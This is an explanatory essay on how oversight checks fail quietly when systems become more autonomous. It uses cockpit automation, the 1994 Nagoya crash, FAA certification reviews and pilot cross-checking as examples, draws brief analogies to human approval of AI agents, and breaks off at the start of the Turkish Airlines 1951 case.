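# Extending Old Oversight Procedures to More Autonomous Systems: Automated Cockpits and AI Agents

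## How cockpits were automated, and what it means for oversight to fail quietly

Incremental oversight keeps artificial intelligence (AI) systems in check by adapting existing procedures step by step as the systems gain autonomy. Reviews, tests and approvals of individual actions continue, with changes to suit the newer system. Civil aviation has worked this way for much longer. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators automated the cockpit over several decades while keeping many of the checks from older aircraft, and accident investigators have documented what happened in unusual detail. A carried-over procedure is a check that dates from a less autonomous system and stays in use for a more autonomous one. Such a procedure often still works, but sometimes it stops working and its results don't show the failure.

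### From three crew members to two

In a large airliner of the 1960s, most readings had their own dial. *Flight deck developments* (Ford, 1995) describes how instruments multiplied until the 1970s and kept a sizeable crew fully occupied. On large jets that crew was usually a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer, who ran the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel. The number of warning and caution alerts also grew, from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747, according to *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980).

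Three devices then took over much of the flying. An autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold or change the aircraft's heading, altitude and attitude. An autothrottle sets engine thrust. A flight management computer stores the route and the aircraft's performance figures, and directs the autopilot and autothrottle along the planned path. Early autopilots had little connection to other equipment. Rudisill's *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a NASA study of what spacecraft designers could learn from airliners, describes how the flight management system joined these separate systems and made it possible to control an entire flight automatically. Computer screens replaced most of the dials, hence the name "glass cockpit".

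The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 brought this arrangement into airline service in the early 1980s. The motives included fuel economy, precision and the cost of the third crew member. Jean-Pierre Daniel, who had worked on the A310 cockpit, recalled that airlines pressed hard for enough automation to leave the unions no plausible case for a flight engineer (Learmount, *Flight International*, 1996). The unions resisted. United Airlines had to fly the smaller 737 with three crew members until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck* records that by the end of 1978 the company was planning three different cockpit layouts for the 767.

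A US presidential task force settled the matter in July 1981 by concluding that safety did not justify a third crew member on the 757, the 767, the A310 or the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*). Two-pilot jets had flown in the United States since the mid-1960s, and in 1980 they made about 42 percent of scheduled airline passenger departures. But the task force agreed with the main pilots' union that coming technology would probably change the pilot's role significantly over the next twenty years.

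### Pilots, modes and certification

The two pilots divide the work by role. The pilot flying is responsible for the aircraft's path, whether by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft, the automation and the other pilot, and usually handles the radio and reads the checklists. The captain and first officer can each take either role. Automation makes the distinction less sharp, because for most of a flight the pilot flying is also monitoring the autopilot.

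What the automation does depends on its mode, a setting such as "hold this speed" or "climb away from the runway", so the same number can mean different things in different modes. In 1992 an Airbus A320 approached Strasbourg at night in poor weather with the digits 33 on its autopilot panel. In flight path angle mode, they would have meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, about 1,000 feet of descent per minute. But the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where they meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the crash killed 87 people. This is mode confusion, in which the crew believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. Rudisill mentions an apparently similar approach to San Diego in 1990, when a ground proximity warning system alerted the pilots in time. The Strasbourg aircraft had no such system. The San Diego approach was a precursor, an incident without serious harm that shows how a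 later accident could happen.

Certification is a regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets the safety rules, including the rule on the smallest crew that can fly it. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before the FAA approves new cockpit electronics, its staff evaluate whether the equipment meets the requirements and supports the crew's tasks and decisions, according to the Volpe Center's *Composing the Go-To Human Factors Guide for Flight Deck Enhancements* (2017). Manufacturers supply much of the evidence. Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) describes a multi-year simulator programme for the 777-9 in which more than 200 airline pilots took part and crews faced malfunctions without advance notice.

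### Quiet failure

An oversight procedure fails quietly when people still carry it out and get normal results, but it misses the failures that now matter.

Skipping a check is different because it leaves a gap that someone can find. In July 1978 an Allegheny Airlines jet crossed the runway threshold at Rochester, New York, 61 knots above its reference speed and ran off the far end. The copilot had not made the required callouts of speed and descent rate, and the captain had landed despite three automatic alerts. Investigators could identify each omission. A check can also fail visibly. At Denver in 1976 the stall warning of a Texas International DC-9 went off during takeoff although speed and attitude were normal. The crew abandoned the takeoff and overran the runway. The defect did so much damage that nobody could overlook it afterwards. Wiener and Curry discuss both accidents.

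A written log is a check that can fail quietly. Plant managers have long required operators to write down instrument readings at intervals, so that they keep paying attention to a process that rarely changes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The log would then look complete to an auditor even if the operators had not been paying attention.

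An oversight procedure can fail quietly even if the person stays attentive, because the faults it needs to catch can change. Suppose an airline clerk checks 1,000 flight plans a month by redoing the sums. Dispatchers work by hand, and each month they make 100 arithmetic errors and copy 5 positions wrongly from the chart. The clerk finds 95 of the arithmetic errors but none of the wrong positions, because the sums can be correct even when a position is wrong. Then the airline buys a computer. Arithmetic errors fall to 20 a month, but dispatchers now type positions on a keyboard and get 40 of them wrong. The clerk's manager also runs a seeded test, inserting known errors and recording whether the clerk catches them. The inserted errors are still arithmetic errors, as they were before the airline bought the computer.

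| Per month | By hand | With the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Slips of arithmetic | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong positions | 5 | 40 |
| Faults caught | 95 | 19 |
| Faults missed | 10 | 41 |
| Miss rate (share of faults let through) | 10% | 68% |
| Score on the seeded test | 95% | 95% |

The clerk catches a share *a* of the visible faults, and visible faults make up a share *p* of all faults, so the clerk catches *p* × *a* of all faults. The seeded test measures *a*, which stays at 0.95, but the computer lowered *p* from 0.95 to 0.33. The manager's other figures look like good news, because the total number of faults really has dropped, from 105 to 60, and the clerk reports far fewer of them. Only a count of the faults the clerk missed would reveal the change, and those tend to be found one at a time, during flight.

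Something like this did happen with navigation. Inertial navigation systems were more accurate than the methods they replaced, but crews had to type in their starting position, and Wiener and Curry describe one crew who entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one. Neither the crew nor the equipment detected the error until after takeoff. According to the FAA's *Cockpit Human Factors Research Requirements* (1989), automation reduces the number of small errors but increases the number of large ones, and a single wrong keystroke can go undetected for hours until the aircraft reaches the point on the route that it affects. The document also acknowledges that no database of error types and frequencies existed. The FAA was relying on field studies and reports, and nobody could calculate *p* for a real cockpit.

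### The warnings of 1980 and 1983

Wiener and Curry published their paper before the 757 or the 767 had carried passengers. They argued that the question was now whether a machine should perform a given cockpit function, rather than whether it could, and they thought cockpit automation might already have gone too far. They also wrote that autopilots have a disconcerting way of failing "gracefully". One of their cases was the Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that crashed near Miami in December 1972. The crew had put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet while they dealt with a landing gear light that would not come on. The autopilot disengaged, the aircraft began a slow descent, and an altitude alert chimed, but the crew noticed none of it and flew into the ground.

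Wiener and Curry had less evidence on the loss of flying skills. They knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on it, but they had a letter from an airline training manager who had seen good first officers grow inactive or complacent after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these pilots went back to the older 707 to train as captains, the airline had to double their enroute training time. Wiener and Curry also suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous, since it works well enough that people stop expecting it to fail. But they credited the ground proximity warning system with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, and they thought it unrealistic to call for a halt to automation. They wanted designers and airlines to proceed carefully and to watch training and daily operations for signs of problems.

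Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the general argument three years later. Her paper is mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

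An operator who has to take over in an emergency needs more skill than average, but skills fade without use. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may overshoot and set the process swinging, where a practised operator would bring it to a new level with a few smooth actions. The expert may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Diagnosis also suffers, because people best recall the knowledge they use often. Operators also need a current picture of the process. In manual plants, they would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form one, but an emergency doesn't allow that time.

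People also have trouble monitoring automation. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge writes that people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Monitoring therefore has to be left to alarms, and someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Even an attentive person cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer was installed because it decides faster and on more information than a person can. The person can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, so Bainbridge calls the monitoring task impossible.

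Her paper makes two further points that help explain why such a failure can go unnoticed. First, automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until it reaches its limits. This happened in 1985, when a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated as far as it could, and the aircraft then fell into an uncontrolled dive before the pilot recovered it. Second, the first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators, and the arrangement is "riding on their skills". If she is right, a monitoring procedure can work well for years and then weaken as those people retire, even if the procedure itself doesn't change.

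The obvious remedy is for operators to practice, either by hand for part of each shift or in a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and better automation gives operators fewer real occasions to practice. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper relies on other people's studies, some of which don't closely match a pilot's work. Wiener and Curry had already pointed out that vigilance research mostly tested simple perception, such as spotting a light, whereas a pilot who checks the fuel has to combine distance, speed and rate of consumption. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which people did better with manual control of a single loop but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) acknowledges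 that highly automated airliners have generally had a better safety record than the generation before them. The argument gives good reason to doubt that people will watch and take over as well as they did when they also did the work, but it does not show that automation makes a system less safe.

### AI agents and permission prompts

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, a text window for running programs and changing files. An agent asked to repair software, for example, reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Before a step that could do damage, such as deleting a folder, it may stop and show a permission prompt, which displays the command and asks a person to allow or refuse it.

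As several writers have said, the person at the keyboard now has much the same two duties as Bainbridge's operator. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentator's blog series, applies her paper to office work in which agents act while a human monitors and may step in. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* takes four concerns from aviation and process control: poor vigilance, difficult takeovers, loss of skill, and too much trust in the machine's output. These claims are mostly extrapolations, not measurements of people working with agents. One of Bainbridge's own conclusions gives some reason to worry less, since she found that humans can be impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure, and a permission prompt can often wait.

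Adapting existing checks is still a sensible place to start. Organisations already have trained staff who understand them, whereas a new procedure would require more recruitment and training. Long use has also exposed many of the existing checks' faults, while nobody knows the miss rate of a new one. Boeing reasoned similarly about the cockpit of its 777, which Learmount describes as intentionally evolutionary. The company wanted surroundings that pilots would recognise and as little retraining as possible. The FAA team of 1996 criticised much of what it found, but it also advised care with any change, because the system was already very safe and a change could detract from practices that worked.

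However, a check is tested in use only against the faults that happen to occur. Rudisill notes that pilots have sometimes had to operate highly computerised equipment with procedures from the era of electromechanical instruments.

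## Approving automated cockpits by crew workload: the Nagoya crash and the 1996 FAA review

Until 1965, US rules required a flight engineer on airliners with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The FAA then replaced the weight limit with a test of how much work the crew had to do, which let airlines drop the flight engineer. It kept this test when automated airliners arrived, although by then much of the work had changed from flying the aircraft to instructing and watching the equipment that flew it.

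### What a workload assessment measures

Section 25.1523 of the federal aviation rules, which the FAA quoted in its 1996 review of automated cockpits, requires the minimum crew to be sufficient for safe operation. The regulator has to consider each crew member's workload, how easily they can reach and operate the controls, and the kinds of flight the aircraft will make, such as flights in cloud. Appendix D sets out the criteria, dividing the work into six functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists factors that add to the workload, including the number and urgency of procedures, how long a pilot has to concentrate, and the possibility that one pilot becomes incapacitated. Automation is listed as reducing the workload, and a design gets credit for systems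 that isolate a fault by themselves and so spare the crew some action.

Manufacturers measure workload in several ways. In a timeline analysis, engineers list the tasks in a phase of flight, estimate how long each one takes, and divide the total by the time available. For example, a pilot who has 60 seconds to prepare for a descent and needs 45 seconds for the tasks has a load of 75 percent. If a flight management computer takes over most of the tasks and the rest take 20 seconds, the load falls to 33 percent. Pilots also fly normal and emergency scenarios in simulators and the aircraft, and rate the effort on a scale. Assessors usually compare the results with those of an older aircraft with a good record, so a new cockpit can pass by being no more demanding than the old one.

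By this standard, automation was an obvious improvement. The 1981 presidential task force could also use the standard to judge aircraft that no airline had flown yet. The manufacturers' analyses predicted that each pilot would have less work in these aircraft than in the smaller two-pilot jets already in service.

But a workload figure covers only the tasks on the list. Suppose that on one descent in a thousand the pilot is mistaken about which mode the autopilot is in. The workload on that descent is still 33 percent, as on the other 999. The pilot's own rating would not reveal the error either, because someone who misunderstands a machine feels no extra effort until it does something unexpected. An assessor could watch for such errors during the trials, but a hundred simulated descents would probably contain none.

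### One hundred seconds at Nagoya

On the evening of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 carrying two pilots, 13 cabin crew and 256 passengers approached Nagoya, Japan, in good weather with the runway in sight. It crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), attributed the accident to a chain of twelve factors, beginning when the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever.

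In a go-around, the pilots abandon a landing and climb away to try again. On the A300-600, they start one with a "go lever" on the thrust levers, and its design makes it possible to trigger it by accident while adjusting the thrust. The first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered it about 5.5 kilometres from the runway. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

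| Seconds | Event | Angle of the stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the go lever at about 1,070 feet | −5.3° |
| 7 | The captain tells him to disengage it | −5.3° |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on, in go-around mode | −5.3° |
| 31 | The stabiliser gets close to its nose-up limit | −12.3° |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots | −12.3° |
| 52 | An automatic protection against stalls adds thrust | −12.3° |
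| 58 | The captain takes the controls | −12.3° |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust to climb | −12.3° |
| 86 | The nose drops after a steep climb to about 1,730 feet | −7.4° |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground | |

Two surfaces on the tail pitch the nose up or down. The horizontal stabiliser is a small wing whose angle sets the aircraft's balance. The elevators are flaps along its rear edge, which the pilot moves with the control column. In go-around mode, the autopilots were commanding a climb, while the first officer, on the captain's instructions, pushed the column forward to get back down to the normal approach path. His push moved the elevators to lower the nose, while the autopilots turned the stabiliser to raise it.

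For a while the two effects cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, so the approach looked recoverable. But the stabiliser with its elevators has about three times the area of the elevators alone, and each degree it moves has considerably more effect. When the first officer disconnected the autopilots, the stabiliser stayed where it was. Two seconds later he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. The added thrust then pitched the nose up further. Pitch passed 40 degrees as the speed fell to 115 knots, and the aircraft stalled.

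This was a subtler kind of mode confusion than at Strasbourg. The captain named go-around mode aloud 25 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, and again at 40 seconds, although Learmount inferred from the crew's actions that they had not realised they were in it. The pilots apparently did not know how to leave the mode. They had to select both a new lateral mode and a new vertical mode, but the investigators concluded that they had probably used only the landing mode button, which has no effect in that situation. At 53 seconds the captain, evidently puzzled, asked about the landing mode.

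The investigators could not establish why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had already cancelled the go-around. He had also flown Boeing 747s and may have expected to overpower the autopilot by hand. Even on the A300-600, pilots could help the autopilot by putting some pressure on the column while the plane was lining up with the approach path. The operating manual warned against doing this in go-around mode. But it also said that pilots could override the autopilot as a protection if it behaved abnormally, without explaining how to tell the two situations apart.

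No component failed, and the recorded movement of the stabiliser matched a computer simulation of the system working as designed. When the first officer triggered the lever, the pilots were flying a normal approach that any timeline analysis would have passed. The workload became severe afterwards. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the first officer was so busy following the captain's instructions that he had almost no capacity to act on his own. But the misunderstanding caused that workload, so an assessor who assumes that the crew understands the equipment would not predict it.

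The 1981 task force may still have been right about the third crew member. The L-1011 that flew into the ground near Miami in 1972 had a flight engineer, and he did not notice the descent either.

### Three earlier incidents and a recommended modification

The autopilot rule in force at the time, section 25.1329, required that pilots be able to disengage an autopilot "quickly and positively", and that the cockpit show its current mode. The A300-600 had a disconnect button, which the crew eventually used, and a mode display, which they read repeatedly. The rule did not address what would happen if the crew pushed against an autopilot they had forgotten or misunderstood.

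European certifiers' answer to that question for go-around mode made the accident possible. Learmount reports that they required the autopilot to stay engaged in that mode if the pilot did nothing more than apply force to the column. They were thinking of an automatic landing in fog, when a pilot may decide at the last moment to climb away and an accidental nudge could interrupt the climb. The FAA had accepted disconnection by force on aircraft for which it led the certification. The European requirement protected crews from a disturbed go-around close to the ground, but it also meant that a pilot could end up pushing against an engaged autopilot, which the certifiers apparently considered less likely.

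Airbus and the regulators had evidence of the other danger well before Nagoya. In March 1985 the stabiliser and elevators of an A300-600 ended up opposed after the autopilot changed to altitude hold. Airbus designed a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled the column with more than 15 kilograms of force, and the French authorities approved it in March 1988. The modification did not work in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing. In January 1989 the crew of an A300 at Helsinki triggered the go lever by accident, as the first officer would at Nagoya. In February 1991 the pilot of an Interflug A310 at Moscow pushed against an autopilot in go-around mode, and the aircraft went through several extreme pitch oscillations before the crew regained control.

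On 24 June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a further modification, which made the force disconnect work in go-around mode above 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission judged that this modification would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya and kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state. China Airlines received notice of the modification in July 1993 but had not made it to the aircraft before the crash.

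China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair, because Airbus had classed the modification as "Recommended", one step below "Mandatory", and had not explained the three incidents together or in detail. The airline had six aircraft of the type, with two of these computers in each, and six spares. It had sent four computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992. At that average of six a year, modifying the twelve computers in service would have taken two years, even if none of them needed repair twice. No computer needed repair between the notice and the crash, so the airline modified none. After the crash, Taiwan's authorities ordered the airline to modify the computers promptly, and it finished the work in about four months.

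The crew's training records show that an item can be marked as completed while leaving doubt about what was tested. After the Moscow incident, the training company that worked for Airbus added a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around to its simulator course. The first officer took that course in late 1992, and his instructor marked the item as completed. But the check sheet he had received beforehand did not include it, and the investigators could not determine whether or how he had done the exercise. The captain trained in another simulator, using an old check sheet that also lacked the item. That simulator did not reproduce what happens when a pilot pushes against the autopilot in go-around mode, although the investigators could not say whether this mattered. China Airlines had used the Moscow incident to train its pilots, but it did so before these two joined the A300-600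 fleet.

### What the FAA's team found in 1996

After Nagoya, the FAA office responsible for certifying large aircraft set up a team to find out whether the problem affected more than one aircraft type. The team included test pilots, engineers and human performance specialists from the FAA, NASA and the European Joint Aviation Authorities. Researchers from Ohio State University, the University of Illinois and the University of Texas advised them. The team looked at automated aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, including the Boeing 737 and the then-new 777.

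The team relied on accident and incident reports, published research, pilots' confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and meetings with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations, and carried out no experiments. It listed 24 accidents and incidents, 13 involving Airbus aircraft and six involving Boeing aircraft. The team chose these cases as examples, so they show the kinds of error that happened but not how often, and they cannot be used to rank the manufacturers. Agreement among such different sources is the strongest support for the team's general conclusion. The team heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type it had been asked to study.

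The FAA team traced the problem to several features of the cockpit. The display showed modes as short codes, sometimes for only a few seconds, beside more conspicuous readings of speed and altitude. On some aircraft, the button for a mode lit up when a pilot pressed it, whether or not the mode had engaged. Manufacturers used different names for modes that did nearly the same thing. There were also many modes. A 747-400 crew, for example, had several ways to descend. No airline that answered the team's question used every mode it had, although the airlines had collectively asked for all of them.

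Some modes also changed without any action by the crew. In September 1994, five months after Nagoya, a Tarom A310 on approach to Paris-Orly exceeded the speed limit for its flap setting, and the automatic system changed mode and added power. The stabiliser moved to full nose-up for reasons that were still unknown when the team wrote. The crew pushed the column forward to stay on the path, and the aircraft stalled before they recovered it. The autopilot was already off, so a modification that disconnects it would not have helped.

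The Japanese investigators found fault with the training at China Airlines, but poor training alone does not explain such events. On 30 June 1994 an A330 crashed at Toulouse on a flight operated by Airbus itself. During a simulated engine failure, the automatic system changed to a mode that aimed for a set altitude, with no protection against pitching up too far. The aircraft lost speed and went out of control. Still, training was limited at many airlines. Kathy Abbott of NASA, who co-chaired the team, told Learmount that most pilots learned to manage the automation on the job and needed about a year of airline flying to become competent.

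The team also found that some crews in trouble switched the automation on, although designers and regulators had expected a confused crew to switch it off and fly by hand. The team thought the Nagoya crew engaged the autopilots to get back to the approach path, but the Japanese investigators thought the first officer might have pressed the switch unintentionally. At Bucharest in 1995, another Tarom crew tried to engage the autopilot as their A310 rolled over because of unequal engine thrust. Pilots had come to trust the equipment, partly because it was so reliable, and some were perhaps less confident in their own flying.

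### Why workload had crowded out error

The team wrote that workload was "the major human performance consideration" in the existing certification rules for large aircraft, and that certifiers did not examine crew error and its consequences as extensively. It wanted them to consider searching for errors that a design invites just as fundamental as analyzing workload. The team thought such a search might have revealed both the conflict between pilot and autopilot at Nagoya and the problem with the descent display at Strasbourg.

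One section of the rules did require designers to minimise crew errors that could create additional hazards, and many others required that a manoeuvre should not need exceptional skill, alertness or strength. But certifiers lacked a way to judge whether a cockpit met such a requirement. They had established criteria for workload but relied on the evaluator's opinion to assess confusion, and different FAA offices could reach different decisions about similar equipment.

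Certifiers often evaluated the complete cockpit only near the end of design, during flight tests, when changes were expensive. Manufacturers then sometimes wrote a crew procedure instead of changing the equipment. The review team worried that a later revision might remove the procedure because nobody would remember which defect it compensated for. Applicants could also argue that the FAA had approved the same feature before. The team accepted this argument in some cases but warned that it let old approvals override newer knowledge of what went wrong.

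The Strasbourg crash also gives reason to doubt that searching for errors would have been enough. During certification of the A320, someone pointed out that the displays of descent angle and descent rate looked similar. The certifiers concluded that the mode display and other instruments would compensate and that the crew would follow procedures for monitoring the descent. They had identified the right hazard but relied on the crew's attention to contain it. The 1996 team admitted that existing methods of error analysis might be inadequate and that better ones could take a lot of time and effort.

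The workload test still measured what the FAA had introduced it to measure. The automated aircraft had the better safety record, and nothing in the team's evidence suggested that two pilots could not do the work. But regulators had mistakenly come to treat a pass as the main evidence that people could operate the cockpit safely, even as the remaining accidents increasingly involved crews who had time to do the work but misunderstood what the equipment was doing.

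### Using precursors as a measure of safety

The team argued that accidents had become too rare for a feature to be judged safe because it had not caused one, a claim it had often heard. Worldwide, airline jets had two to three accidents per million departures, a rate that had hardly changed in twenty years. At two per million, a fleet making 100,000 departures a year would average one accident every five years. A confusing display that doubled the risk would raise that average to two, but chance could easily produce either number with or without the display. Traffic had meanwhile almost doubled, from 8 million to more than 15 million departures a year, so an unchanged rate meant more accidents.

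The team therefore asked the FAA to lead the industry in using precursors (incidents, common errors, and difficulties that pilots had in training) as an additional measure. Precursors happen much more often than accidents, and they show what kind of mistake a design makes likely. The accident list gives a second precursor to the Strasbourg crash, besides the San Diego approach. In 1988, an A320 crew approaching Gatwick meant to follow a three-degree slope but had the aircraft in vertical speed mode, and they almost landed three miles short. The list also includes incidents at Helsinki and Moscow that preceded the Nagoya crash.

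But the formal reporting system was poorly suited to finding such cases. US airlines had to report mechanical failures, but the rules did not specifically cover difficulties between crews and automation, so a crew that fought a working autopilot and recovered had no mechanical failure to report. Airlines told the team that when they did describe such a problem, the manufacturer often replied that it was unique to them. Manufacturers complained that airlines sent them too little data. Major US airlines had planned to begin exchanging safety data on 22 January 1996, but legal worries stopped them. The airlines feared that the data would reach the public or a court, and pilots feared punishment.

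Nagoya complicates the case for better reporting, because Airbus already knew of all three earlier incidents, understood that they were similar, and had designed a remedy. Three to four years passed between an incident and the resulting modification, which airlines then received as a recommendation. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission wrote that the French authorities should have made it compulsory earlier. The FAA team described the incentives behind such delays. The manufacturer often pays for a change that a regulator orders, whereas the airline often pays for a recommended one. The cost is certain, but the accident that the change is meant to prevent may never happen. Counting precursor incidents can reveal a hazard, but someone also has to decide how many justify ordering a change.

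### The slow change in the rules

Regulators acted quickly on the specific defect once people had died, but much more slowly on the way they approved cockpits.

| Action | Date | Time after Nagoya |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan orders China Airlines to modify its aircraft promptly | May 1994 | 1 week |
| France makes the modification compulsory within 24 months | August 1994 | 4 months |
| A US order requires it within 60 days | November 1994 | 6 months |
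| Europe drops its ban on disconnection by force in go-around mode | March 1996 | 2 years |
| The FAA revises its autopilot rule | 2006 | 12 years |
| The FAA's rule on crew error takes effect | 2013 | 19 years |

Some safety investigators recommended more than the first orders required. The US order of 1994 covered only the 1993 modification and changes to the flight manual. The US National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to require an autopilot that disconnects at any altitude and in any mode when the pilot applies force to the controls, and a clear alert whenever the stabiliser moves. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission asked for a similar warning and for a review of whether pilots under stress could understand the automatic system. It doubted that routine training could prepare crews for every such situation.

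The 2006 revision of the autopilot rule, Section 25.1329, addressed the general problem. An autopilot may no longer create a potential hazard when the crew applies force against it. Designers also have to minimise crew errors and confusion about what the system is doing, and the cockpit has to show mode changes that the system makes by itself. An A300-600 without the force disconnect in go-around mode would have had difficulty meeting the first requirement.

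Section 25.1302 took effect in 2013, seventeen years after the team had asked for crew error to become part of certification. When the review came out, Learmount reported that the team expected specific improvements "over the next five or more years". European regulators adopted a similar rule in 2007. Section 25.1302 requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to allow the crew to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. A manufacturer therefore has to consider what happens when the crew makes a mistake, in addition to showing that the crew can do the work, as the workload rule requires.

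The rule has two limits. First, regulators must still judge what is practicable or reasonable to expect, so the rule only partly supplies the standard that was missing in 1996. Second, a certification rule generally applies only to designs submitted after it takes effect. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, and manufacturers keep developing older types, including the Boeing 737, whose MAX version entered certification before the FAA adopted the rule.

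In September 2013, two months after the US rule took effect, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint FAA and industry group, reported on how cockpit automation had fared since the 1996 review. Abbott, by then at the FAA, was again one of the leaders. The group had better data on ordinary flying than the 1996 team. Besides accident reports and confidential reports from pilots, it analysed observations by trained people who had sat in the cockpit on normal airline flights, which were the kind of precursor data the 1996 team had wanted.

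The group found major improvements in design, training and daily operation since 1996, and the accident rate was at its lowest ever. It also credited pilots with managing many malfunctions and surprises that would otherwise count against the system. But its 29 findings and 18 recommendations covered several of the old problems. Crews still confused autopilot modes and made errors programming the flight management computer. Some relied too much on the automation and were reluctant to step in.

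The group also tracked cross-verification errors, in which one pilot fails to check what the other has entered or selected. At Nagoya the captain told the first officer to change the mode, and the investigators concluded that the captain did not properly check the display to see whether the mode had changed.

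## Relying on a second pilot to watch the automation: Turkish Airlines 1951

Airlines developed cross-checking so that one pilot could catch the other's mistakes. When the pilot flying sets a new altitude, the pilot monitoring confirms it on the display. During a descent, one of them calls out "1,000 feet" and "500 feet", and at each height the crew should check that the approach is still in order. On critical checklists, one pilot reads each item aloud and the other must answer. When autopilots and autothrottles took over much of the flying, airlines kept these procedures and expected the two pilots to catch the automation's mistakes as well.

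### How well pilots caught each other's errors

Cross-checking had weaknesses before anyone applied it to automation. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It identified 302 crew errors in the records. Of these, 232 were original mistakes, such as omitting a checklist or descending too low. The other 70 were failures by another crew member to notice or challenge one of those mistakes, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

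These figures do not give a miss rate, because the sample leaves out the flights on which a colleague spoke up and nothing happened. The investigators also could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed the mistake or seen it and kept quiet.

The NTSB thought that errors of omission might be especially hard to catch. If a captain should abandon an approach and doesn't, there is no single moment when the first officer clearly should object, and he may wait, hoping the captain is about to act. The evidence for this is weak. Omissions made up 56 percent of the unchallenged mistakes, but they were also 53 percent of all the original mistakes. The difference was larger for poor tactical decisions, which were 22 percent of the original mistakes and 40 percent of the unchallenged ones, and most of those unchallenged decisions were failures to act.

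None of the 37 accidents involved the newest automated cockpits, so the study mostly describes people watching people.

### Watching a machine

A pilot can see a colleague reach for a lever, hear him announce what he is doing, and ask him why. When an autothrottle changes mode, the only direct sign is usually a new word at the top of a screen. Many airlines therefore extended callouts to the automation by having pilots read each mode change aloud. Airbus prescribed this for all its aircraft. Boeing's manual for the 737-800 required pilots to verify mode changes and described calling them out as good practice.

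In an eye-tracking study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested how pilots watch the automation. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with several events that made the automation hard to follow. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and what they did, and assessed how well they understood the system. The pilots watched basic flight data much more than the mode display. They often failed to verify modes they had selected or to notice when the system changed mode on its own. Some read the display but did not work out what the mode would make the aircraft do. The researchers attributed this partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge and partly to equipment that gave too little feedback about what it was doing.

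The study covered one aircraft type, and its events came much closer together than they would on an airline flight. In normal service a pilot may watch for years without seeing a fault, and Bainbridge doubted that people could keep up such uneventful watching. In a related problem, automation complacency, people check a machine less because it has nearly always been right. A 2004 British study found that pilots have more trouble noticing a malfunction in a system that is generally reliable. It is reasonable to spend less attention on an instrument that is almost never wrong when other tasks are waiting, although the word "complacency" makes this sound like laziness. The same reasoning would apply to someone who approves an AI agent's actions after hundreds of harmless ones.

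### The approach to Amsterdam

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, with 128 passengers and seven crew, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol. Nine people died, including all three pilots. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the captain was training a first officer who had flown about 4,000 hours in the air force but was on only his seventeenth supervised airline flight. Turkish Airlines added a safety pilot for the first twenty of these flights, who sat behind the other two and had to warn the captain of anything irregular.

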